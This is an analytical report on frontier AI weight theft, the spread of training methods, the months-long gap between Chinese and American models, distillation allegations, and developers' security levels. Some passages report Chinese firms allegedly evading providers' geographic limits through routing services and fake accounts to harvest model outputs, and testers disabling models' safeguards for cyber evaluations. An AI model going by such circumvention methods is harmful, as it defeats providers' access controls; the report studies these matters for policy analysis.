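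A state can begin earlier, though, by placing people in AI companies and breaking into their networks years before there is a model worth taking. An agent already in place then needs days or weeks to steal it. Kokotajlo's claim that spying does not speed up with research would matter less in that case, because the slow work would be done before the takeoff began. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he later co-wrote, China steals such a model before the leader tightens its security.

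He accepted that spying technology would improve as fast as any other, but thought defences would improve as well. He also thought successful spying needed human agents to rise through the ranks of the organisations they spied on. The leader would have the better AI for both attack and defence, unless it reserved its best models for research. A thief with a recently stolen model would be close behind, and could use its copy to look for a way to steal the next one.

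## The view that rivals catch up without stealing weights

Stealing a model helps a rival only if the rival would otherwise stay behind, and some people doubt that it would. Ideas spread between companies without theft, and matching a given result gets cheaper every year. On this view, leads shrink whether or not the leader guards its weights. Fast Company Middle East quotes Shayne Longpre, an MIT doctoral researcher who studies AI policy, as saying that "the moat is shrinking". He argues that freely available models are closing in on the best private ones.

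### How methods spread

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them. These developers could invent better methods than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods or distil the leaders' models. Epoch AI doubts that they will out-invent companies with more chips for experiments and more money for staff, so their chances depend largely on how easily they can copy.

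The simplest way for rivals to copy the leaders is to read what they publish. Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change employers, as some did in moving from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that by 2023 such moves had become the main way that more efficient methods spread, because the leading companies had stopped publishing them.

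Researchers also gossip. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research writes that he often hears about one AI company from friends at another. He guesses that a job at a leading developer would tell him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. But he was thinking of information that helps make AI safe, and he is better connected than most outsiders, so a rival's engineers looking for training methods might be further behind.

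A product can also reveal its maker's methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders can partly infer a model's design from its test scores, answers and response speed. Some training tricks leave no visible sign, but others are obvious to any user, such as the idea of a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem in many steps before it answers.

A product proves that its capabilities are possible, even when it reveals nothing about how it works. Other developers then put serious effort into a problem they might have thought hopeless. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because runners kept breaking that barrier after Roger Bannister showed in 1954 that it was possible.

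Companies also make the same discoveries independently. DeepMind published an influential finding about how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data, but Shlegeris says people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew it.

Guarding the weights doesn't stop rivals from learning through staff gossip or by seeing what a company's products can do. Stricter limits on what staff may say, and to whom, would slow the gossip, but a company can't hide the abilities of a product it sells.

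### How long imitation has taken

Three breakthroughs have dates that allow a comparison. The lag in the table runs from the leader's public announcement.

| Breakthrough | Announced | Follower | What the follower achieved | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | Gopher (DeepMind) | A better model | 7 months |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | OPT-175B (Meta) | An equally good model, shared openly | 23 months |
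| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind) | Late 2020 | RoseTTAFold (University of Washington) | Somewhat lower accuracy | 7 months |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | R1 (DeepSeek) | Matched the full version of o1, with published weights | 4 months |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Roughly level with the full o1 on Epoch AI's index, or slightly ahead | 6½ months |

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* reports that a rich competitor needed seven months to produce a model better than GPT-3, but anyone who relied on openly shared models had to wait almost two years.

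#### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. DeepMind showed it at an international contest in late 2020 but did not publish the full method until July 2021. By then a team led by David Baker had released its own structure predictor, RoseTTAFold. The team knew that AlphaFold 2 compared related protein sequences using attention, a mechanism also used in language models, and that it predicted the finished structure directly from those sequences. According to Epoch AI, the team did not know AlphaFold 2's detailed design, training objective or training techniques.

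Epoch AI estimated from a published graph that RoseTTAFold was about 80 percent accurate and AlphaFold 2 about 90 percent. RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much compute. A strong team with only a rough description of AlphaFold 2 could therefore get close to its accuracy, though not match it. But the team trained RoseTTAFold in four weeks on 64 chips, and no university could reproduce a frontier language model with that much compute, however well it understood the method.

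#### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, according to the timeline in Kellogg's *What's R1 & Everything Else?* (2025). Within five days, a group at Hong Kong University had replicated R1's results, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had announced a fully open version. Meta reportedly set up teams to study and imitate R1, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek-R1 triggers boom in reasoning-enabled language models*. Google responded to o1 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, according to Wolfe's *Demystifying Reasoning Models*. By the end of March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, against 142.7 for o1, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

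Some companies may have been even faster. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Epoch AI also estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the compute that o1 did, but its figure for o1 is a guess.

These lags leave out the time that OpenAI kept the method secret. Shlegeris dates OpenAI's early work on reasoning, then known as Q*, to November 2023 at the latest, ten months before o1-preview. Counted from then, DeepSeek was 14 months behind rather than four, so competitors caught up quickly only after they could see the product. Shlegeris has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew the method.

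### Last year's result gets cheaper

Imitators also benefit from falling costs. Pilz and colleagues describe how money becomes performance in two steps:

performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(investment))

Better chips raise *f*ₕ, the amount of computation a dollar buys, and better algorithms raise *f*ₐ, the amount of performance that computation produces. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

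The falling cost of AI performance has two effects. Under the *access effect*, a given level of performance costs less each year, so a poorer developer can eventually reach it. Under the *performance effect*, a given budget buys better performance each year, which benefits the richest developer too. The leader therefore reaches a new ability first. Others reach it as the price falls, but by then the leader has moved on. The poorer developer catches up completely only where performance has a ceiling. For example, software that reads handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s and had little room left to improve.

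Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much better methods helped across 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

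The period effect is 0.69 for the newest models relative to the oldest. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would need 10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so methods shared across the field improved a little over threefold a year, which fits the threefold estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use.

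The compute needed for a modest result fell much faster. Among major developers, the amount needed to score 15 percent on the exam, after correcting for lucky guesses, fell 50-fold. But roughly half of the improvement came from methods specific to individual companies. Mertens and colleagues conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

#### The lag that remains when every method spreads

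Better methods don't close the gap with the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of those models' performance to the amount of training compute. The top models at the end of their data used almost 5,000 times as much compute as those at the start. They left out reasoning models and relied on outside estimates for many private ones, so the exact share is uncertain.

A simple calculation shows what this means for a poorer rival. Suppose the rival learns every method the moment the leader uses it, but trains with a tenth of the leader's compute:

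lag in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ rival's compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year for both the leader and the rival, the rival reaches the leader's present level after about ten months. If the rival's compute stays fixed and its effective compute grows only threefold a year through better algorithms, it takes about 25 months. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a lag can remain even when no method stays secret.

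Epoch AI also doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. A developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. The leaders also copy, by learning from open models and hiring their rivals' researchers. As a rough guide to how much copying helps, Epoch AI cites an economic study of other industries, which found that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent. Epoch AI thinks distillation helps more than that, but probably not enough to close a tenfold gap.

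Stolen weights already contain the results of the leader's training compute, and compute is the part of a lead that spreads most slowly. This is a difficulty for the view that theft adds little.

### What slows diffusion

Developers publish far less than they used to. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Rivals who can't read about a method have to rediscover it, hire someone who knows it or wait for a leak.

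Keeping the model private slows rivals further, because they cannot study it, distil it or even be sure what is possible. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, expect this to become more common as AI gets better at research, since a company has little reason to sell competitors a tool that would help them catch up. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear opinion in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research internal, and a fifth expected a public release. Some pointed to pressures against secrecy, including the need for income, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. Companies could also sell a weaker version and keep the full one private.

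Competition has recently shortened the delay between training a model and releasing it. OpenAI finished the main part of GPT-4's training about seven months before its release, and Shlegeris doubts that the company could wait that long now. He expects delays to lengthen again if one company gets clearly ahead by using its AI to speed up its research.

Such a company would also gain directly from the private model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI said in September that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the research speedup as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but thought it could later widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

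Judging by the reasoning models, a rival's lag behind what the leader privately has is roughly the time the leader withholds a model plus the time the rival takes to imitate it. For DeepSeek, that was ten months plus four, or 14 months. If OpenAI had been doing research at five times the normal speed, it would have made almost six years of ordinary progress in that time.

### The reply from those who stress security

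People who worry about theft can accept all of this and still point out that imitation takes months. If AI is speeding up research, that delay could determine who stays ahead, and a theft could eliminate it.

DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's reasoning models about four months after OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview. A thief who stole o1-preview on its release and needed three months to adapt it would have gained only a month. A spy who took OpenAI's early reasoning prototype in November 2023 could have had it running by February 2024, eleven months before R1. But that prototype was probably much weaker than o1, and the idea behind it may have been more useful than its weights.

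Delaney and Acharya likewise argue that a country close behind could reach the frontier by theft only if it took internal models when they were new.

People also disagree about what counts as ordinary diffusion. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner complains that a spy could learn AI companies' secrets at any San Francisco party or by looking through office windows. He regards such leaks as a security failure that companies could fix, whereas people who expect leads to shrink anyway treat them as a normal part of the industry. OpenAI's ten months of secrecy support him to some extent, since the company kept an important method from its competitors without the protections he wants. But even perfect secrecy about methods would not have stopped others from reacting once o1 was on sale.

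### How to test the view

If leads shrink through ordinary diffusion, rivals should start catching up when a model or its results become public, no matter when the leader first had the model. If rivals repeatedly matched abilities the leader had not yet shown, that would be evidence of theft or leaks, unless they had made the same discoveries themselves.

Companies without a spy agency behind them should also catch up about as fast as Chinese companies with similar compute. Google and the academics behind RoseTTAFold fit this prediction, but their examples don't rule out that theft helped someone else. A developer that protects its weights better than its competitors should not stay ahead longer if it releases its models just as quickly.

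On the compute view, a rival with fewer chips falls further behind every month if each side depends mostly on its own research. If most progress instead comes from ideas that everyone can use, the rival's lag in months should stay about the same, as long as both sides' compute grows at the same rate. The size of that lag still depends on compute, so the two views differ less than these predictions suggest. The know-how view predicts that teams without experienced staff from the leader will struggle, which RoseTTAFold partly contradicts.

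Models withheld from general release offer the clearest test of whether rivals catch up because they know what is possible or because they can use the product. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but published its test results about a month after staff began using it. Rivals therefore knew what it could do but could not use or distil it. If they matched it as quickly as they matched o1, knowing that something is possible would seem to matter more than access to the product. A much longer delay would suggest that past leads shrank mainly because companies sold their best models. If a developer keeps even the test results secret, this comparison is impossible until it reveals what it had.

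## What the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models shows

Nobody has publicly established that China stole a frontier model's weights, yet Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones. Their record is the best available evidence on how long a lead lasts when rivals can only buy, study and imitate the leader's products. The gap is hard to measure, and estimates for a single Chinese model have ranged from two to eight months.

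### From DeepSeek's R1 to Kimi K3

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has the longest record of the gap. American developers have made every model that has ranked first on it since 2023. Over that period, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The gap first drew wide attention in January 2025. DeepSeek, which had started as a side project at a Chinese hedge fund, was little known until its R1 model wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, about three points less than OpenAI's full o1, released only six weeks earlier.

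By July 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3 had reached 145.3, just short of the 146.8 that OpenAI's o3 had scored in April. Chinese progress on this measure then stalled. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the top American score to 154.0. The gap grew from about two points to about nine in five months. Each score is uncertain by several points, so Chinese models may have improved slowly rather than stalled, but the gap grew too much for noise to explain.

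The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, also found a lag that autumn. In September it found DeepSeek's models behind the best American ones, according to NIST, its parent agency. In November CAISI (2025) judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time, but still behind leading American models.

The gap narrowed again in 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 were as good at cyber attacks as closed models six to ten months older. By June 2026 the lag had fallen to four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a corporate network that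 would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than any earlier open-weight model. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, declared in the title of a report that China had caught up.

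Other observers thought the gap had shrunk but not closed. In his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated it at perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months and was confident of at least four.

### Why the estimates disagree

The measured gap depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as good as American models two months older on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. UK AISI's short cyber tasks put it five months behind. CAISI (2026) put it eight months behind, which is about the usual gap between the two countries on CAISI's measure.

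#### Public and private tests

CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumes that:

probability of success = σ(model's ability − question's difficulty)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the scores, giving equal weight to five subjects. It then checks how long ago an American model had the same ability. On its scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 12 times the odds of solving any given task.

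Six of CAISI's nine benchmarks show where the difference lies.

| Test | Where the questions come from | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025, competition mathematics | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing faults in software | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | CAISI's selection from a public platform | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% |
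| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | CAISI's own, unpublished | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | Unpublished, though a few outside parties may have seen them | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek's model came close to the American ones on the public exams and beat Opus 4.6 at mathematics, but it was far behind on the unpublished tests. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, or tune a model to the kind of task they know outsiders will check. But this can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek also did badly on the hacking challenges, which came from a public platform. The public exams are also easier, and when every model scores above 90 percent, they can't show much difference.

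CAISI's duties include advancing American leadership in AI, so it may welcome a large American lead. But it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, which limits how much any such preference could have affected the figure. DeepSeek chose which of its own results to publish.

#### Percentages and months

Stanford University's AI Index 2026 put the American lead on a public leaderboard at 2.7 percent in March 2026. This cannot be compared directly with the eight-month figure, because converting a gap in scores into time requires knowing how fast scores are rising.

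In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, reported a 3 percent gap between Anthropic's best model and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives their scores as 83.4 and 81.1 out of 100, which means V4.1 Flash missed about 14 percent more points. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

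A combined score also depends on what goes into it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) compared Kimi K3 with American models on two indexes. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's, though the Epoch AI figure uses a preliminary score that scaling01 worked out from early results. Tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58 percent of Artificial Analysis's index, and scaling01 thinks the index measures everyday usefulness more than general ability.

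K3's results were very uneven. It took first place in a test where people compare web pages built by models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. But it solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90 percent. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks. Two-thirds of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cyber skills.

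Cyber was a particular weakness. A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, which was only a month older and reached step 11. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so customers would not have seen the full difference between the American models and K3.

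#### Open-weight and Chinese models

UK AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, which is close to comparing Chinese models with American ones because the best open-weight models have been Chinese. China's best model must be at least as good as its best open-weight one, so an open-weight lag of four to seven months is, if anything, a slight overestimate of China's lag in cyber skills. The overestimate could grow if Chinese developers began to keep their best models private. Alibaba used to offer its largest models only as a paid service.

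#### Looking back and looking forward

Most estimates of the gap measure how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. The calendar lead is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's current ability, which is longer than the first measure if the follower is improving more slowly than the leader.

Looking back, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind on Epoch AI's index. Looking forward, scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of about nine to 14 months. The projection relies on an estimated score for Mythos and a straight trend line, so the exact date is unreliable. But the two estimates show that the same evidence can support a gap of either five months or nearly a year.

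#### Released and internal models

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Kimi K3 came out almost five months after that February date and scored about 155.5 on Epoch AI's index, below Mythos's estimated 161. If scaling01's projection is right, China would match Mythos just over a year after staff began using it.

Public estimates of the gap leave out internal models, which matter most for the argument about theft. American developers may also spend longer on safety tests before a release, and scaling01 thought this could add another month to the true gap.

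### Late 2026

Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the gap on LiveBench fell from 15 percent early in 2026 to 9 percent in May and 3 percent in October. But less than two months later, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article suggested that China could now be up to nine months behind, compared with an estimate of three to six months for open-weight models in September. It also cited an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

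Part of the change comes from Artificial Analysis having recently revised its index. Chinese models were slightly further behind on the tests it added, including one that tracks how often a model makes things up. American developers had also released much better models in the autumn. In July, scaling01's trend lines for the same index showed Moonshot overtaking Anthropic in February 2027, but by late November Moonshot was 18 points behind.

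Timing explains some of these swings. Developers release models every few months, so the gap looks smallest just after a big Chinese release and largest just after an American one. Observers who declared the race over in January 2025 or July 2026 did so when the gap was unusually small.

The same lag in months can also mean a larger difference in ability. Epoch AI (2026) found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on its index. Gaining 8 points would take almost seven months at the usual rate of about 14 points a year, so the frontier must have moved faster than usual. The Chinese lag was also about four months in July 2025, but the difference was only about two points. Mowshowitz made the same observation about Kimi K3, writing that "the months are denser now".

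Over the whole period, the lag has gone up and down without closing. UK AISI's cyber tests give the best evidence of a lasting improvement, because they use the same 70 tasks for old and new models. But the tests don't cover the American models released in the autumn. UK AISI also warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the sudden jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

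### The distillation allegations

American companies and officials say Chinese developers have narrowed the gap by distilling American models. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI alleged in a memo to a House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had used outside routing services to get around OpenAI's geographical limits and collect ChatGPT's answers. The same day, Google reported campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to reproduce its Gemini model's reasoning, though it attributed them only to private companies. Fox News described both in a report on a third allegation, that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fake accounts to extract American technology.

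The White House made the same accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused Moonshot and MiniMax as well as DeepSeek.

The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the most detailed official account in a joint advisory on 8 September. It names six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory lists which American model each company targeted and how the companies disguised their requests, and dates the activity to late 2024 onwards. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies'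 strategy for developing models.

Several leading Chinese laboratories reject the claim that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware, which is narrower than denying that they used it. Toner told the Senate that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation, although she doubts it is the main reason they have kept up.

The American developers making these accusations compete with the companies they accuse and would benefit from limits on them. But the advisory gives details about particular models and methods, which makes the basic claim hard to dismiss. None of these accusations is about stolen weights.

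### How much distillation explains

Observers disagreed about how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. Lambert thought it contributed a relatively small amount at most. He has built open models and favours them, so he may be inclined to credit Moonshot's engineers. Mowshowitz, who is much more worried about open-weight models, thought that distillation, probably from Fable 5, clearly contributed but was nowhere near the whole explanation.

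The dates support something like Mowshowitz's view. Fable 5 went on sale only 37 days before K3 came out. Moonshot can hardly have trained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch on Fable's answers in that time, but it could have used them in post-training. Mowshowitz judged that K3 was closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining, the earlier stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text.

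Moonshot also made progress of its own. It says changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as the previous generation at turning compute into ability. One change builds on a technique academics published in late 2024. Chinese companies also serve fewer customers, so they can use a larger share of their chips for training. Lambert thinks catching up takes fewer resources than inventing something new.

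Skill at training models is also spread across many Chinese companies. Within about a year, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot each produced a model that was China's best on at least one of the measures above. Gul lists about a dozen others that maintain their own models. Distillation could have helped all of them, but a company that could not train good models would gain little from training on the answers of a rival's model.

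The Decoder reads K3's weak cyber results as support for the distillation allegations. American developers block many requests for help with cyber attacks, so a model trained on their models' answers would have learned less about hacking. The inference is reasonable, but K3 was also weak at advanced mathematics, which no safeguard blocks. Moonshot may have put more effort into the web design and coding tasks that customers notice.

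#### A rough check against compute

The formula for how far a rival with less compute falls behind can help test whether the gap needs a special explanation. It assumes that both sides' effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and that every method spreads immediately. If China has a sixteenth of the American compute for training, as IFP estimates, the predicted lag is about 12 months. If it has a fifth, roughly the national ratio after counting rented chips, the lag is about seven months.

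Epoch AI's average is also seven months. At the ratio of five to one, ordinary diffusion and China's own compute could therefore explain the whole observed gap without distillation. At 16 to one, something else must have the same effect as roughly tripling China's compute. That could be distillation, better engineering or both. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about half of the American lead. So the answer depends heavily on how many chips Chinese developers have for training, which nobody outside the companies knows.

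The record over time doesn't show a strong effect from distillation either. If large-scale distillation began in late 2024, it was under way throughout the second half of 2025, when Chinese models stalled on Epoch AI's index. On Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01 found that Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones since sometime between August and October 2025, and listed distillation among the possible causes, along with tuning for well-known tests and luck.

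#### The crackdown as a test

New limits on distillation may provide a better test of how much Chinese developers depend on it. In October 2026, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and developers increasingly hide the reasoning steps that make a model's answers most useful to copy. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek is struggling with these limits. If distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy, new Chinese models should fall well behind over the next year.

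The wider gap in November is not yet evidence that the new defences against distillation are slowing Chinese companies. Kimi K3.1 Pro was probably in training before the defences could have had much effect, and American companies had just released several strong models. Washington also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies that month, and Reuters reported that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. If Chinese progress slows in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was less distillation or less compute.

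Mythos Preview seemed to offer a test of how quickly rivals could catch up with a model they could not use, but that test did not last long either. Rivals knew from April what Mythos could do. By June, Anthropic was selling Fable 5, which scores about the same on Epoch AI's index, so anyone could try to distil a model of that level after about two months. Kimi K3 did not match either model in July, but two months was too short to show how quickly a rival would catch up without access to such a model.

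### Whether stolen weights played any part

Stolen weights probably don't explain the publicly available Chinese models. A stolen copy of an American frontier model would have that model's cyber skills, because safeguards block those skills without removing them from the weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had nothing like them. Moonshot's models are also open-weight, so American developers can inspect them for signs of copying, which would make publishing a disguised copy very risky.

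This doesn't rule out that an intelligence agency stole a model and kept it to itself, because that would not have affected Alibaba's or Moonshot's benchmark scores.

DeepSeek's success in 2025 barely changed Greenblatt's forecast, because he already expected theft. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a rival would be one month behind if it stole a model, and its lag without theft turns out to be six months instead of the expected 12. A forecaster who expected theft would still predict a one-month lag, while one who expected no theft would have to cut the prediction from 12 months to six.

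| Chance of a successful theft | Expected lag if it would be 12 months without theft | Expected lag if it would be six months without theft | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 months | 1.5 months | 0.6 months |
| 50% | 6.5 months | 3.5 months | 3 months |
| 10% | 10.9 months | 5.5 months | 5.4 months |

DeepSeek should barely change the forecast of someone who is almost certain of theft, but someone who trusts American security should revise theirs by almost half a year. The same reasoning applies to Kimi K3. People who found K3 alarming were assuming, perhaps without noticing, that American weights were safe.

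Greenblatt's argument holds for the size of the gap on the day a stolen model starts working, but DeepSeek's success is also evidence about what would happen afterwards. A country whose engineers can build K3 with far fewer chips than their American competitors would probably adapt a stolen model quickly and improve it well. That weakens the know-how view and suggests that a thief might make up for part of its compute shortage. So even someone who already expected theft has reason to be slightly more pessimistic about the leader's prospects.

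The same record gives a rough idea of how much a theft could have added at different times. In July 2025 the best released American model was about two points ahead of the best Chinese one on Epoch AI's index, within the uncertainty of a single score, so stealing it would have gained China almost nothing. In December 2025 the gap was about nine points, or nearly eight months of progress at the usual rate, and a theft would have gained it much more, less the time needed to get the copy working. In July 2026 Fable 5, the released successor to the unreleased Mythos Preview, was four or five points ahead of Kimi K3. These figures cover only the abilities that benchmarks measure and leave out any speedup that a stolen model might give to the thief's own research. No rival is publicly known to have had such a model.

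## How well frontier developers protect their weights

No developer publishes a full account of its security. Anthropic (2026) cuts parts of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, partly to avoid helping attackers. Outsiders must rely on companies' commitments, estimates by specialists who deal with the companies, and publicly known breaches. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that no American developer could reliably stop a top-priority operation by a state such as China.

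### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require

RAND's security levels build on each other. To meet SL3, which should stop criminal groups, a developer mostly has to reduce the number of ways to reach the weights, by keeping fewer copies on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people and programs access.

SL4 should stop most ordinary state operations. To reach it, the developer also has to assume that an intruder will get in somewhere. It limits how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that a theft takes long enough for staff to notice, though compressing the weights would shorten that time. The developer also relies more on hardware protection, such as chips that decrypt the weights only inside the processor, and vets its staff more thoroughly.

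At SL5, the developer trains and studies its models on networks with almost no outside connections. It also has to check its equipment and suppliers for tampering.

Isolating models conflicts with the way developers make money. RAND assumes that customers need online access to frontier models at any time, which limits how far a company can isolate them. An unreleased model is easier to isolate, and its theft would matter most, but the company's own researchers would still want to use it every day. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group working out how to reach SL5. In her May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open question whether developers could keep running models for users at all at that level.

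### What the developers promise

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels tie safeguards to how dangerous a model is. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. These measures are mainly meant to stop attackers who don't work for a state.

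Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month. According to Anthropic's policy change log (2026), the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders from the threats it covers. It now excludes all sophisticated insiders and any state-compromised insider. RAND's SL3 should stop insider threats as well as criminals, so ASL-3 may protect weights less than its name suggests.

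Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 once models can stand in for the few leading experts in new chemical and biological weapons, or can automate the work of top research teams. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic itself plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3. For automated research, it plans ambitious security research and closer monitoring of its own development work, but it doesn't promise to reach a particular RAND security level.

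Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. When it announced the change, it also cited RAND's judgement that strong protection against state attackers is not currently possible and will require help from the national security community.

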